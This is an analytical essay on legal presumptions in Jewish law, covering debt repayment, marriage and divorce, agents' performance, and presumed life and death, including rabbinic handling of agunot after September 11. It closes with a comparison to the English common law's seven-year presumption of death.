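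If that history is right, the rabbis themselves believed that a presumption about conduct could weaken over time. Even so, they kept the Torah's rule and added a safeguard rather than start disbelieving people who deny their debts.

### How these presumptions differ from prior status

An unpaid loan also has a last known status. The borrower took the money, and nobody saw him give it back. Yet if the lender has no written bond, the court believes a borrower who says he paid when the loan fell due. The debt's earlier status is therefore not enough for the court to take money from the man who holds it, but Resh Lakish's presumption is. Rabbi Yehoshua made a similar distinction in the case of the bride.

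Presumptions about conduct can also be false, because they are claims about what people do. The rule of prior status does not depend on how often baths leak, so no survey of baths would refute it. Resh Lakish, however, made a claim about how borrowers behave, and Abaye and Rava answered him by describing a reason people have to pay early. The Jewish Encyclopedia lists similar presumptions, including that no woman would tell her husband to his face that he had divorced her if he had not, and that nobody lets himself be robbed without a struggle.

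Because such claims can be wrong, some jurists preferred to check them. In *Tav Lemeitav Tan Du Mi-Lemeitav Armalu* (2004), the law professor Ruth Halperin-Kaddari cites the Talmudic encyclopedia, which reports that many medieval authorities held that nobody should rely on a presumption about human nature when it is possible to investigate. Ri's view that a tenant should ask whether the owner searched the house is consistent with this.

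### "Better to live as two"

A claim about how people behave can be true in one century and false in another. The longest argument about this concerns another remark of Resh Lakish, that it is better for a woman to live as two than alone.

The remark matters in Jewish divorce law, which requires a husband to give his wife a bill of divorce, called a get, of his own free will. If he refuses or disappears, she is an agunah, a woman chained to the marriage, and cannot remarry. She needs no get if she shows that she married by mistake, because such a marriage was never valid. The remark seems to rule out this claim, since a woman who would accept any husband cannot say that she would have refused this one.

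In tractate Bava Kamma, the rabbis discuss a childless widow who must marry her husband's brother unless he releases her. The brother has a repulsive skin disease. They ask why she cannot say that she would never have married into the family if she had foreseen this, and they answer with Resh Lakish's remark. In Yevamot 118b, they use the same remark when discussing a husband who grants his wife a divorce in her absence during a quarrel. They ask whether the divorce benefits her or whether she would still rather be married.

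Three other rabbis add similar sayings in Yevamot. One says that a woman whose husband is as small as an ant still takes her seat among the great. An early teaching then gives a cynical explanation, that all these wives take lovers and pass the children off as their husbands'. Halperin-Kaddari notes that Rashi thought Resh Lakish was quoting a proverb that women used, while a source from the early medieval academies of Babylonia describes the sayings as popular proverbs in Babylonia.

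### Are such presumptions permanent?

Emanuel Rackman, an American Orthodox rabbi, thought the remark no longer described women. According to Yated Ne'eman's *The Saga of the International Beit Din*, he announced plans in 1975 for a court that would set the remark aside and annul the marriages of women whose husbands refused a divorce.

Joseph B. Soloveitchik, the leading Talmudist of American Modern Orthodoxy, answered that year in an address to graduates of Yeshiva University's rabbinical seminary, *Remarks Made to RIETS Rabbinic Alumni*. He argued that the Talmud's presumptions rest on "permanent ontological principles" rather than on passing patterns of behavior. He traced this one to God's words to Eve in Genesis 3:16, "thy desire shall be to thy husband", and said that women will always suffer more from solitude than men do, whatever their social position.

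He also argued that scholars may develop Jewish law from within but may not revise it by explaining its premises through history or psychology. A psychological explanation of why Euclid believed that parallel lines never meet, he reasoned, would not change the postulate. Many laws rest on presumptions, and he warned that anyone who began to reassess them would destroy Judaism.

The comparison with geometry works well for a legislator's rule but less well for a claim about what people want. Soloveitchik defended the remark as such a claim when he said that loneliness frightens women more. The warning about consequences gives judges a reason to be cautious, but it is not evidence that the claim is true. His principle is also broader than his example, because he had a verse for the remark about marriage, while the Talmud cites none for the claim that borrowers do not pay early.

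Halperin-Kaddari objects that none of the primary sources she examined calls the remark a chazaka, and that Soloveitchik seems to be the only one who treated it as one. She concedes that the label does not settle the question, partly because a parallel saying, that all women wish to be betrothed, is called one. Her better evidence is that leading authorities made exceptions. Yitzchak Elchanan Spector, in the nineteenth century, held that the remark does not apply to defects for which a court could force a husband to divorce, such as impotence. He compared marriage with a sale, in which local custom decides which defects let a buyer cancel. On that view, the list of defects could change with society even if the remark stayed in force.

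Moshe Feinstein, a leading American authority of the twentieth century, voided marriages in which the husband had been impotent or insane before the wedding. He thought the remark applied to a healthy husband with a diseased brother, not to a diseased husband. When a questioner suggested that women had become choosier, Feinstein replied that most women had cared whom they married in Talmudic times too. On another occasion, though, he allowed for social change. Drawing on the early teaching about lovers, he said the remark should not apply to women who no longer worry about adultery, since they do not need a husband as cover.

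### Rackman's court

Rackman's court published its principles in 1997. In *Freeing Agunot*, Aranoff (2005), a supporter of the court and director of the organization that published the principles with Rackman, says that most of the court's cases involved men who abused their wives or children. The court held that such a man already had a personality disorder at the wedding and that his bride did not know this, so her consent was mistaken. Aranoff points out that the husbands were attentive during courtship and became abusive early in the marriage, and that attempts to reform abusers often fail. She adds that rabbis have presumed, without direct evidence, that impotence and epilepsy predated a marriage.

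The Orthodox rabbinate largely rejected the court. In *Survey of Recent Halakhic Periodical Literature* (1998), Rabbi J. David Bleich, the court's most detailed critic, quotes its statement that the remark is "outmoded" because women now have economic and social autonomy. He replies that the remark was never a generalization about women. The widow in Bava Kamma needed a court to read an unspoken condition into her marriage, which a court can do only if everyone understands the condition. Her claim therefore fails if even a few women would have accepted the risk. Bleich argues that a change in what most women prefer makes no difference, because some women today knowingly marry deeply flawed men.

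This is a better defense of the old ruling than Soloveitchik's, because it does not depend on the nature of women. It comes from *Beit ha-Levi*, a work by Soloveitchik's great-grandfather and namesake. But Bleich reports that the same work distinguishes the widow's case from the case of a wife whose husband was diseased. The wife resembles a buyer of defective goods, who can cancel the sale even if somebody else would have bought them. On this reading, as on Spector's and Feinstein's, the remark does not rule out a claim by a wife who discovers a grave defect in her husband, so the court did not need to call it outmoded.

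The court still had to show that the defect existed at the wedding. Bleich argues that it probably could not, because under the presumption of prior status the law dates a change as late as possible. An unhappy marriage can make a man cruel, so his cruelty may have begun after the wedding. In Bleich's view, even an earlier tendency would not be enough to void the marriage. If a husband with untreated glaucoma goes blind years after the wedding, no authority voids the marriage. A violent temper is less certain to lead to violence than glaucoma is to lead to blindness, because people can control themselves.

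The law does not always do so. With the ritual bath, the bather's earlier impurity helped push the date back. A defender of the court could say that the wife's unmarried status before the wedding likewise counts against the marriage. But the Tosafist who gave a bride's unmarried status no weight against her bodily status might reject this argument.

Bleich also holds that a wife who stays after discovering the defect has accepted it. Aranoff answers that many wives stay because they fear violence, or because a rabbi has urged them to try counseling. Michael Broyde later criticized a book that proposed extending mistaken marriage to defects that arise after the wedding. In his abstract, in Daat Torah's *An Unsuccessful Defense of the Beit Din of Rabbi Emanuel Rackman* (2022), he says that neither the legal sources nor the rulings cited in the book support this extension.

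Bleich's most damaging objection is to the court's suggestion that refusing a divorce may itself be a sign of sadism. If a refusal proved a defect that voids the marriage, no wife would ever need a get. In a passage quoted in Daat Torah's *R Rackman* (2021), Rackman himself had worried that people would say Jewish marriage bonds "are made of straw".

The evidence about when a defect began also varies from case to case. A man who turns violent within weeks of the wedding was very likely dangerous before it, and Aranoff's argument is strongest there. Rackman went much further, telling the news agency JTA that behavior that appears even twenty years into a marriage can show a predisposition. But twenty years is also long enough for a man to change.

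## When are a person's word and an agent's performance presumed good?

Jewish law usually presumes that a person is honest and observant until someone shows otherwise. People rely on this presumption of fitness whenever they eat at a neighbor's table or accept two strangers as witnesses. By contrast, Rackman's court took a husband's later cruelty as evidence that he had been unfit when he married.

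Avraham reports a dispute over whether fitness is a prior status or an estimate of what ordinary people are like. The dispute matters once someone has done wrong. Ohr Somayach's *Finding the Filched Fowl* describes a kosher supervisor who admits he stole at 9 p.m. but wants $150 for the first half of the night, because he was fit until then. If fitness is a prior status, that supports his claim, since the theft happened at a known time. If fitness is only an estimate, the theft also suggests what sort of man he was at eight o'clock, though it doesn't prove he had done anything wrong by then.

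The two views also differ when two witnesses say a man stole and two deny it. The man keeps his fitness under Heller's rule for such conflicts only if that fitness is a prior status.

An estimate also depends on the population. If most farmers in a district stop tithing, people can no longer reasonably assume that a farmer they don't know there tithes, even though he was born innocent like everyone else. The rabbis' rule for doubtful produce shows that, at least for tithes, they relied on how people behaved.

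### One witness or two

Jachter (2024), in *A Ba'al Teshuva Child Trusting His Mother's Kashrut*, explains that the Torah requires two witnesses in monetary and criminal cases, and that changes in personal status also need two. One witness is enough for ritual prohibitions, so a guest may rely on the cook's word that the meat is kosher. A slaughterer may likewise vouch for his own knife. The rabbis asked why he then had to show it to a scholar before he began. Yochanan answered, in Hadran's text of Chullin 10b, that this was only out of respect for the scholar.

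In money cases, the parties can give one man more credibility than the law would. Hadran's *Gittin 64* cites an early teaching that if a debtor gives a third party money to pay a creditor, and the debtor and creditor disagree about the amount owed, the third party's word prevails over both. The rabbis explained that people may give up money they are owed, so they can also agree to accept someone's word about it.

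Nobody can waive the requirements of a divorce in this way. Suppose a man holding a bill of divorce says the husband gave it to him to divorce the wife, while the husband says he only left it with him for safekeeping. Rav Huna believed the husband, because he lived in the same town as his wife and could have handed it to her himself. Rav Chisda believed the man holding it, because the husband had chosen to trust him.

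Some people receive more trust than usual, such as a *chaver*, a man known to be scrupulous about tithes and purity. According to an early teaching on Sefaria, if a *chaver* dies and leaves a storehouse full of produce, the law presumes that he tithed it, even if the produce had been there only that day. The crop was untithed when he harvested it and would otherwise be presumed untithed still, but his reputation outweighs that prior status, even though nobody saw him tithe.

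### The stranger who says he is a priest

A man who claims to be a priest stands to gain, because priests may eat terumah. In a Mishnah quoted in My Jewish Learning's *Ketubot 24*, two men of unknown lineage arrive and each says that he is a priest. Nobody has to believe them, but if each says that the other is a priest, people do believe them.

An early teaching in Hadran's *Ketubot 24* limits this trust. Each man's word allows the other to eat terumah, but establishing the other's lineage for marriage takes two witnesses. OU Torah's *Kesubos* reports Rashi's explanation that the rabbis set a higher standard for priestly lineage. Rabbi Yehuda required two witnesses even for terumah.

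One explanation of Rabbi Yehuda's view is that he suspected the men of trading favors. Steinsaltz Center gives another, that he thought eating terumah also gave a man the status of a priest for marriage. If so, a man could eat terumah on one witness's word and so establish a priestly lineage, which one witness could not establish directly. Rabbi Yehuda therefore wanted full proof before the man ate terumah. The other rabbis avoided the problem by judging terumah and lineage separately, so they could be more trusting about terumah.

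The Talmud also discusses priests who returned from the Babylonian exile and could not find their family records. They were allowed to keep eating terumah, as they had in exile, and an early rabbi concluded that presumptive status is a great thing. Hadran's *Ketubot 25* reports that the rabbis asked what was so great about it if the priests only continued their old practice. The rabbis answered that in exile the priests had eaten terumah required by rabbinic law, but now they ate terumah required by the Torah. A status accepted for a lesser matter had carried over to a greater one, the kind of step that worried Rabbi Yehuda.

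A challenge can raise the standard of proof. According to *Mishnayos Kesuvos Perek 2 Mishnah 8*, Rabbi Elazar accepted one witness to a man's priesthood unless someone challenged the claim, and Rabban Shimon ben Gamliel accepted one witness without mentioning challengers. The rabbis wondered whether the two men disagreed about whether one challenger was enough, but rejected this because, as Sefaria records, Yochanan said everyone agreed that a challenge takes at least two people.

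Disbelieving someone can sometimes lead to the lenient ruling. Sefaria's *Contemporary Halakhic Problems, Vol VI, Chapter 11 Issues Concerning Kohanim* describes a newly observant man who was married to a non-Jewish woman. She seemed eligible to convert, but a priest may not marry a convert, so the couple's future depended on whether he was a priest. The chapter tentatively interprets Moshe Feinstein as giving no credence to people who do not observe the law, even if they grew up knowing nothing about it.

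### What ends the trust

Jachter cites the Mishnah's rule that a person who does not keep a law is not believed about it. The loss of credibility is limited by subject, so a man who ignores the tithing rules stops being believed about tithes first.

The rule can be harsh within families. A responsum quoted by Drisha (2024) concerns elderly parents in Moscow in 1933 who ate at the tables of their grown children. The children ate meat that had not been ritually slaughtered, and most of them had rejected religion. Under the ordinary rule, the parents could not trust them about food, so they could not eat meat there even when they needed it for their health.

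Sefaria explains that Feinstein permitted such meals by allowing an observant person to rely on personal knowledge that a relative is honest and wants to respect the family's observance. He compared this knowledge to real proof. The exception is sensible because the general rule infers what people would serve others from what they eat themselves, and a parent may know that this inference is wrong. The exception is less useful to strangers, who don't have this knowledge.

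People may also doubt a man's skill without doubting his honesty. The Rosh reported that communities in his time generally appointed experts instead of relying on butchers for every check. Yeshiva.co cites a later authority's explanation that some checks were too complicated for certain butchers, who might not admit it, and that deliberate deceit was not the concern. Presuming that a butcher is honest does not establish that he is skilled enough, because he can miss a defect and sincerely report that he found nothing wrong.

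### The agent who never came back

An agent is presumed to carry out his assignment, even when he cannot confirm that he did. Suppose a man tells an agent to betroth a woman for him without saying which one, and the agent dies before he returns. Yochanan ruled that the man is now forbidden to every woman in the world, because he probably has a wife somewhere, and any woman he courts might be her mother, daughter or sister. According to OU Torah's *Nazir*, Rav Yitzchak bar Yosef transmitted this ruling. He is the same man whose report about circumcision Abaye trusted, to his harm.

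In Hadran's *Nazir 12*, Resh Lakish objected with a case about birds. A person completing his purification sets aside two birds, one for each of two offerings, and one flies away. All other birds in the world remain permitted, although any of them might be the one that escaped. Yochanan replied that birds move around, so one may assume that any given bird belongs to the majority. A woman returns to her home, even if the agent met her in the market, so she counts as staying in place, and the law ignores majorities for things that stay in place.

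The ban is narrower than "every woman in the world" suggests. Rava said that Yochanan would let the man marry a woman who had no unmarried daughter, granddaughter, mother, maternal grandmother or sister when he appointed the agent. A sister who was married then does not count, even if she was divorced soon afterward and the agent could have met her. Maimonides adopted these limits, according to OU Torah's *1,507. An Agent Who Dies*.

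The rule about the married sister depends on what the sender had authorized. The rabbis first suggested that he might have meant the agent to betroth a woman who became available on the way, just as someone who vows to pay for a nazirite's offerings can fulfill the vow with a person who becomes a nazirite later. They answered that a man appoints an agent only for what he could do himself at that moment, and he could not have betrothed a married woman. The presumption that the agent did his job therefore does not cover women he had no authority to betroth.

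The Tosafists raised a further difficulty: if the agent probably betrothed a woman to the sender, any woman another man wants to marry might already be the sender's wife. Newman (2015), in *Nazir 9*, reports their answer that other men may rely on the majority, since nearly all women are permitted to them. Only the sender is forbidden, as a rabbinic penalty for carelessly failing to name a woman.

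Calling the ban a penalty avoids two problems with Yochanan's rule about things that stay in their place. The first is that the risk is very small. Suppose the agent was equally likely to choose any of 1,000 single women, and the woman his sender now wants to marry has one single sister. The chance that the agent betrothed the sister is at most 1 in 1,000. The second is that if women count as staying in their place, it is hard to see why other men may follow the majority. But calling the ban a penalty also makes the case weaker evidence that agents can be trusted. According to All Daf's *The Chazakah That a Shali'ach Fulfils His Mission*, the Tosafists did not consider the agent's success a proper presumption, since the woman might have refused, but they held that the rabbis would not have imposed the penalty if agents did not usually do as they were told.

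### Rav Nachman and Rav Sheshet

The main dispute about agents begins with an eruv, the food deposit that extends how far a person may walk on the Sabbath. A man loads the food onto a monkey or an elephant and tells an agent to take it and put it in place. Rav Chisda said that the man must watch the animal arrive. The rabbis asked how the man knows that the agent then took the food, and Rav Yechiel answered that agents are presumed to do what they were sent to do. My Jewish Learning's *Eruvin 31* explains that an animal may carry the food because delivery has no legal effect, but a competent agent must place it because that act creates the eruv.

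Rav Nachman limited the presumption that an agent carries out his task to rabbinic laws, such as the eruv, while his colleague Rav Sheshet applied it to Torah laws too. OU Torah's *Siman* cites Rashi's explanation that Rav Nachman drew this distinction because breaking a rabbinic law is less serious if the agent fails. On this explanation, the agent is equally reliable in both cases.

Rav Sheshet offered three proofs, which appear in Hadran's *Eruvin 32*. The first concerns the new grain crop, which the Torah forbids until the priests bring the omer, an offering of barley, on the second day of Passover. People far from Jerusalem may eat the new grain from midday, even though they have not heard that the priests brought the offering. Rav Nachman replied that, according to the Mishnah, this is because the court in charge is not lazy. In one version, he took this reason as support for his own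 view, because it implies that an ordinary agent might be lazy. Rav Sheshet answered that an ordinary agent can also be trusted, but only to finish by the end of the day.

His second proof was the case of a woman who owes sacrifices after childbirth. She puts money in a collection box at the Temple, immerses, and may eat sacrificial food that night without checking that the priests offered her birds. Rav Nachman said she relies on a special presumption that the court of priests does not leave until it has spent all the money in the box.

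The third proof involves the owner of a fig tree who tells someone to fill a basket with its figs. If the owner is scrupulous, Rabbi Yehuda HaNasi allowed people to eat the figs without tithing them, because the owner must have set aside tithes for them from other fruit. His father, Rabban Shimon ben Gamliel, disagreed. Tithes should come from produce that lies next to the produce they cover, and he thought a scrupulous man would not break even this minor rule to save someone else from a major sin. Rav Sheshet argued that, apart from this dispute, both men assumed the owner would do what others relied on him to do. Rav Nachman replied that this trust applies to scrupulous men, who are presumed never to let untithed produce leave their hands.

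Rav Nachman can answer each proof because none of them involves an ordinary agent. They show that, for a Torah law, people may rely on an institution or on a man known to be careful, but not that they may rely on any agent they send.

### Slaughter and terumah

Rav Dimi bar Yosef asked Rav Nachman about two cases. Rav Nachman said that if a man sends an agent to slaughter a chicken and later finds it slaughtered, he may presume that the slaughter was valid. But he said that if a man sends an agent to separate terumah from his produce and later finds it separated, he may not presume that it was done properly.

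Rav Dimi objected that an agent should be presumed to do his job in both cases or in neither. In the passage on Sefaria, Rav Nachman answered that there is no presumption that the agent did either job, since somebody else may have overheard the instruction and acted first. This doesn't matter for the chicken, because most people who slaughter are experts and anyone competent may do it. But only the owner or someone he appoints can separate terumah from the produce. Dafyomi.co.il's *Performing an Act on Behalf of Another Person Without His Consent* traces this requirement to the words "you also" in Numbers 18:28, from which the rabbis learned that an agent must act with the owner's consent.

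So the chicken is permitted no matter who killed it, because most people who slaughter are qualified. The finished work is good evidence that someone did the job but poor evidence of who did it, which matters only for terumah.

### Is the presumption only for strict rulings?

Tractate Gittin shows most clearly that the presumption that agents do their jobs is limited. In one case, a husband and his agent both say that the husband gave the agent a bill of divorce to deliver, and the wife says she received it and then lost it. Yochanan ruled that she cannot remarry without two witnesses. The rabbis asked why she could not rely on the presumption, as in the case of the unnamed bride. They answered that it applies when it leads to strictness, but not when it leads to leniency.

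They also did not grant her the presumption that a wife would not falsely tell her husband to his face that he had divorced her. That presumption holds only when nothing supports her story. Here the two men had already said that the document was on its way, which would make it easier for her to lie.

Weinbach (2011), in *Chullin 12*, concludes that it is doubtful whether an agent did his job, and that this doubt, like any other about Torah law, is resolved strictly. This explains the bride and the divorce, but it gives the presumption little role, since any serious doubt could lead to strictness. It also does not explain the eruv, where people rely on the agent in order to walk farther than they otherwise could. Judah Rosanes argued that the presumption matters there even though doubts about rabbinic law are resolved leniently, because people may not create such a doubt on purpose. In his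 view, the presumption entitles the man to send the agent in the first place.

Medieval authorities disagreed about whether an agent's performance is presumed in matters of Torah law. Rabbenu Tam followed Rav Nachman, citing the rulings about the divorce and the terumah. Others followed Rav Sheshet, because the heads of the Babylonian academies had a tradition that his view prevails over Rav Nachman's in matters of prohibition. The Rosh defended them by arguing that an agent will take care if he knows that his sender will rely on him and would sin if the task were not done. But the owner of a pile of produce will look for the terumah beside it before he eats, so the agent knows that nothing terrible will happen if he does not separate it. On this reading, Rav Sheshet could accept the rulings about divorce and terumah and still rely on an agent's presumed performance to permit something under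 Torah law.

In matters of prohibition, Maimonides applied the presumption that an agent has done his task only when it led to a stricter ruling, and he ruled that produce found tithed is not presumed to have been tithed by the agent. According to Dafyomi.co.il's *When Is There a Chazakah That a Shali'ach Fulfils His Mission?*, the Shulchan Aruch agrees. Moses Isserles adds a second opinion, which permits the produce if the owner finds it tithed but not if he doesn't know whether anyone tithed it, since the agent may have left it untithed, thinking the owner would not touch it until he knew. Elijah of Vilna objected that the Talmud had ruled against the lenient half of this opinion.

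By the Rosh's reasoning, an agent is most trustworthy when he expects nobody to check. Oddly, this gives an owner who is known to inspect the pile less reason to trust the agent without inspecting it. The reasoning also applies only if the agent knows that someone is depending on him. The *Mishnah Berurah*, an influential modern commentary on the Shulchan Aruch, allows the sender of an eruv to rely on the presumption only if the agent explicitly promised to receive the food and put it in place.

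Rosanes noted further limits when he discussed an agent sent to sell a non-Jew a share of a pregnant animal, a sale that would exempt the animal's firstborn from the rules of consecration. The agent may delay because he thinks the birth is some time away, and even a diligent agent may find no buyer. Rosanes held that the presumption does not apply to a task that depends on other people, which is also why the Tosafists doubted that the dead agent had found a bride.

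## How long is a missing person presumed alive?

A bill of divorce becomes void if the husband dies before his agent delivers it, because a dead man cannot divorce his wife. According to the Mishnah in Hadran's *Gittin 28*, an agent who left the husband old or ill should still deliver the document, because the husband is presumed to be alive.

The Mishnah applies this presumption of life in two other cases. A woman from a non-priestly family may eat terumah while married to a priest, and she may continue after he travels overseas. Priests may also sacrifice a sin offering that its owner sent from abroad, although it would be unfit if he had died. The rabbis thought none of the three cases was redundant. The first might have been a concession to necessity, since nobody could send a divorce by agent without the presumption. But a priest's wife can usually eat other food, and priests can decline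 to sacrifice a doubtful offering, so the presumption must hold even when people could avoid relying on it.

The woman who receives the divorce is free of her husband whether or not he was alive at the time. But if he had already died childless, she is a widow and still tied to his brother, whereas if he was alive, she is divorced and his brother has no claim. The *Penei Yehoshua*, an eighteenth-century commentary discussed in Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Iyun in Gittin*, asks why her own last known status, as a woman forbidden to other men, does not count against her. Shkop again relied on the order of the questions, since her status depends on whether the husband is alive. The *Penei Yehoshua* suggests instead that the presumption of life rests on a majority known from experience, which makes it evidence.

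### The very old and the dying

Rava's limits fit the idea that the presumption rests on a majority. He thought the Mishnah applied to a man under eighty, or to an ordinary sick man, since most sick people recover. He did not apply the presumption to a man who had reached eighty, or to one already dying, since most people in that condition die.

Abaye objected with an early teaching that the agent should deliver the divorce even if the husband was a hundred years old. The Talmud first treats this as a refutation, then suggests that a man who has lived so long has shown himself to be an exception. Rashi explained that people between eighty-one and ninety are close to death, but that anyone older is not like other people. A correspondent called this completely implausible, and Avraham, in *Gittin 28*, disagreed. Rashi's explanation is hard to defend as a claim about the odds, because the yearly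 risk of death keeps rising through the nineties. But the early teaching mentions only old age, so it does not affect Rava's limit for the dying.

Danger can remove the presumption of life without creating a presumption of death. Elazar ben Perata, an early rabbi, taught that the law presumes people alive in a besieged town, on a storm-tossed ship or on trial for their lives. Once the town has fallen, the ship is lost or the condemned man is on his way to execution, the restrictions that would follow if he were alive and those that would follow if he were dead both apply. A priest's wife from a non-priestly family must stop eating terumah, in case her husband has died. A priest's daughter married to a non-priest may not go back to eating it, in case her husband is alive.

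### Has he died, or will he die?

A husband can give his wife a bill of divorce that takes effect one hour before his death. According to another early teaching, a priest's wife who receives such a bill must stop eating terumah at once, because he may die within the hour, in which case she is already divorced. Abaye asked how this fits with the Mishnah, which lets a priest's wife eat terumah while her husband is overseas.

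Rava answered that people need not fear that a man has died, but do need to fear that he will die. His colleagues pointed out that Rabbi Meir did not always worry about the future, since he let a buyer drink untithed wine and set the tithes aside later, even though the wineskin might burst first. Rava then concluded that the early rabbis all dismissed the fear that a man had died but disagreed about the fear that he would die.

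A healthy man is about as likely to have died in the last hour as to die in the next, so the odds cannot explain why he is presumed to be alive now but not presumed to stay alive. Rabbenu Crescas, a medieval commentator, explained that every man will certainly die, and that no presumption can oppose a certainty. On this view, a presumption can settle whether a change has happened, but not when an inevitable change will happen.

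A ruling by the Tosafist Menachem of Joigny does not fit this explanation. He held that a girl may not marry at home while her father is abroad, because her father might betroth her to someone there. Yechezkel Landau, an eighteenth-century authority, inferred from this that a presumption applies to the present but cannot be used to predict the future.

The *Penei Yehoshua* considers the presumption of life weak because everyone eventually dies. The presumption also weakens with time. If 2 percent of men die each year, a man who left three months ago has about a 0.5 percent chance of having died, while a man who left 35 years ago has about a 50 percent chance. On one reading of the Talmud, Rabbi Yehuda worried that an absent husband had already died, but the Tosafists assumed that even he would rely on the presumption for a short absence.

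The presumption also has an exception for children's property. A court may not let a relative manage a captive's estate if the heir is a minor, because the captive may have died and the property may already belong to the child. Nahmanides inferred that the presumption of life guides people's own conduct but does not let a court intervene, except in divorce. Israel Isserlein, a fifteenth-century German authority, thought the presumption was generally valid and that the rabbis had merely been stricter here to protect orphans.

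### The chained wife

If a man simply disappears, he is presumed alive no matter how many years pass, so his wife becomes an agunah and may not remarry. Nathan explains in *Preventing an Agunah Crisis in the Wake of the World Trade Center* that if she remarries and her first husband returns, she must leave both men, and the children of her second marriage are mamzerim, whom Jewish law bars from marrying most other Jews.

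A man lost in a shipwreck may still be presumed alive, which prevents his wife from remarrying. In Hadran's *Yevamot 121*, the Sages distinguish between waters with an end and waters without one. Abaye defined waters with an end as those where someone standing in one place can see the shore in all four directions. If a man falls into such water and does not come out in the time it takes to drown, his wife may remarry, because anyone watching would have seen him reach land. If part of the shore is out of sight, he may have come out there, so she may not remarry.

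Rav Sheila once let a woman remarry after her husband drowned in a lake. Rav wanted to excommunicate Rav Sheila, but Samuel suggested asking for his reasons first. Rav Sheila admitted he had misapplied the rule. He had thought still water counted as having an end, and had forgotten that waves could carry a man out of sight.

The Talmud supports the rule with stories of survivors. A fisherman on the Jordan went into a cave after fish and could not find his way out in the dark. He came home the next day to find people mourning him. Rabban Gamliel saw Rabbi Akiva's ship break up, then met him on land. Akiva had drifted ashore on a plank. These stories show that survival is possible, but they are weak evidence of how common it is, because people who drowned could not report what happened to them.

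The rabbis knew that most men lost at sea die. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Social Media, Communication and the “Classic” Aguna, Part I* explains that under Torah law, the wife could rely on this majority and remarry. The rabbis forbade her to remarry because the possible sin was so serious, but if she has already remarried, the court does not make her leave her new husband. Jachter's *The Beth Din of America’s Handling of the World Trade Center Agunot* (2003) cites the Tosafists' explanation that a significant minority of such men survive, the same kind of minority that makes people check vegetables for insects.

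The rabbis were more lenient where survival was much less likely. A witness who saw a man fall into a blazing furnace may testify that he died. A fall into a lions' den is not enough, because the lions might not have killed him.

### What counts as proof of death?

To free a chained wife, courts relax the usual requirement of two male witnesses. They accept one witness, a woman, a slave, hearsay, or someone who mentions the death in passing without realizing it is testimony. Nathan says rabbis have kept adjusting these rules for 2,000 years.

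Although they were lenient about who could testify, they were strict about how a witness identified a body. The witness had to see the face, including the nose, within three days of death. Otherwise, the body needed a very distinctive mark, which later authorities defined as one found on fewer than one person in a thousand.

It is less clear whether a lack of news can count as evidence of death. Rav Ashi thought that if a famous scholar fell into the sea and survived, people would hear of it, so his wife could remarry if they heard nothing. The Talmud rejected this. Isserlein argued that it had rejected only the claim that a scholar's fame was enough. Jews in his day were scattered but in touch with one another, so when a man was lost in a life-threatening situation, Isserlein would let the wife remarry after several years without news.

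Most authorities disagreed, but according to Yeshivat Har Etzion, later authorities revived the argument as communications improved. In the early nineteenth century, Moses Sofer pointed to the post office in every city, and soon afterward Chaim Palagi pointed to fast ships. Moshe Feinstein added newspapers when he considered women whose husbands had disappeared in the Holocaust. He also noted that survivors were searching for their relatives in America, which matters because a man's silence is evidence of his death only if he would want to write if he were alive. Courts rarely rely on this argument alone, because doing so would practically abolish the Talmud's rule.

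### After September 11

After the attacks on the World Trade Center on September 11, 2001, fifteen women in the New York area needed a rabbinical court to establish that their husbands had died. The Beth Din of America, an Orthodox rabbinical court, heard ten of the cases, and Jachter describes how it handled them.

When searchers found remains, the court had to decide whether dental records and DNA could identify them. Two leading Israeli authorities, Shmuel Wosner and Nissim Karelitz, accepted DNA only alongside other evidence. Zalman Nechemia Goldberg, an Israeli rabbinical judge, thought DNA was enough by itself, because an error rate of one in a billion is far below one in a thousand. The court relied partly on DNA, after its members had inspected the medical examiner's laboratory.

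When there were no remains, the court first checked that the husband had been on good terms with his wife, so that he had no obvious reason to vanish, and then tried to establish where he had been. The first plane hit the north tower at 8:46 a.m. and destroyed every way down from the ninety-second floor and above. Nobody on those floors is known to have survived. Phone calls and emails could show that a man was there. Nathan also considers the cards that employees swiped to enter, which are weaker evidence because a man might have lent his card or left the building.

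Once the court had placed a man there, it could compare him with someone who had fallen into a furnace. It also had precedents for collapsed buildings. The Talmud does not treat a collapse as proof of death, but Abraham Isaac Kook, later chief rabbi in Palestine, had accepted one as proof during the First World War. In that case, shelling had buried a railway station with a soldier inside under so much earth that nobody could have survived.

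In one case, a man phoned his wife at 8:20 to say that he had reached his office high in the north tower, and nobody heard from him again. Goldberg presumed that he was still there when the first plane struck 26 minutes later, because nothing had happened to make him leave. This presumption helped to prove that the man was dead. Goldberg could not have reasoned this way about the south tower, because many people left it after the first strike.

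Mendel Senderovic, an American rabbi, objected that if courts may not free a chained wife based on a majority, they can hardly free her based on a presumption, which is weaker. He allowed the woman to remarry by combining the presumption with a majority, since most surviving men would have contacted their families. But the presumption was unusually strong evidence here, because a man who has just arrived at work is very likely to be there half an hour later. Senderovic's objection would matter more if the last call had come the previous day.

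### The seven-year rule

The common law, the judge-made law that began in England, does let the passage of time count as proof of death. A court presumes that a person is dead if nobody who would be expected to hear from them has done so for seven years.

The seven-year period comes from two English statutes. In 1604, Parliament made bigamy a crime but exempted people who remarried after seven years without knowing their absent spouse to be alive. A statute of 1666 dealt with land granted for as long as a named person lived. If that person went overseas, the landowner might never be able to prove that the grant had ended, so the statute required judges to treat the person as dead after seven years unless someone proved otherwise. Judges later extended the idea to other cases.

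English courts then had to decide whether the seven-year rule also set a date of death. In *Nepean v Doe d Knight* (1837), decided in the Exchequer Chamber, Paul Slade Knight claimed land that was to pass to him when his uncle Matthew died. Matthew had gone to America, and his last letter had arrived in May 1807. Knight sued early in 1834. His right had to have arisen within the previous twenty years, so he had to show that Matthew was still alive at the start of 1814. Knight argued that the law should presume Matthew lived until the seven years ended in May 1814, which would have made the claim just in time. The court held that after seven years' silence the law presumes that a person is dead, but does not presume when he died.

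*Re Phené's Trusts* (1870) became the leading authority for this rule. It also settled that anyone claiming a right that depends on the date of death must prove that date. For example, suppose a man was last heard of in 1990, and in 1993 his aunt died and left him money. By 2000 a court would presume that he was dead. But if his children claimed the legacy through him, they would have to prove that he outlived his aunt, and anyone whose claim depended on his dying before her would have to prove that he did.

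This rule makes sense because silence can be good evidence that someone is dead without showing when he died. If a man wrote home every month and then stopped, he more likely died soon after his last letter than exactly seven years later. So if a court presumed that he lived as long as possible, as Knight wanted and as the presumption of prior status can require, it would choose an unlikely date.

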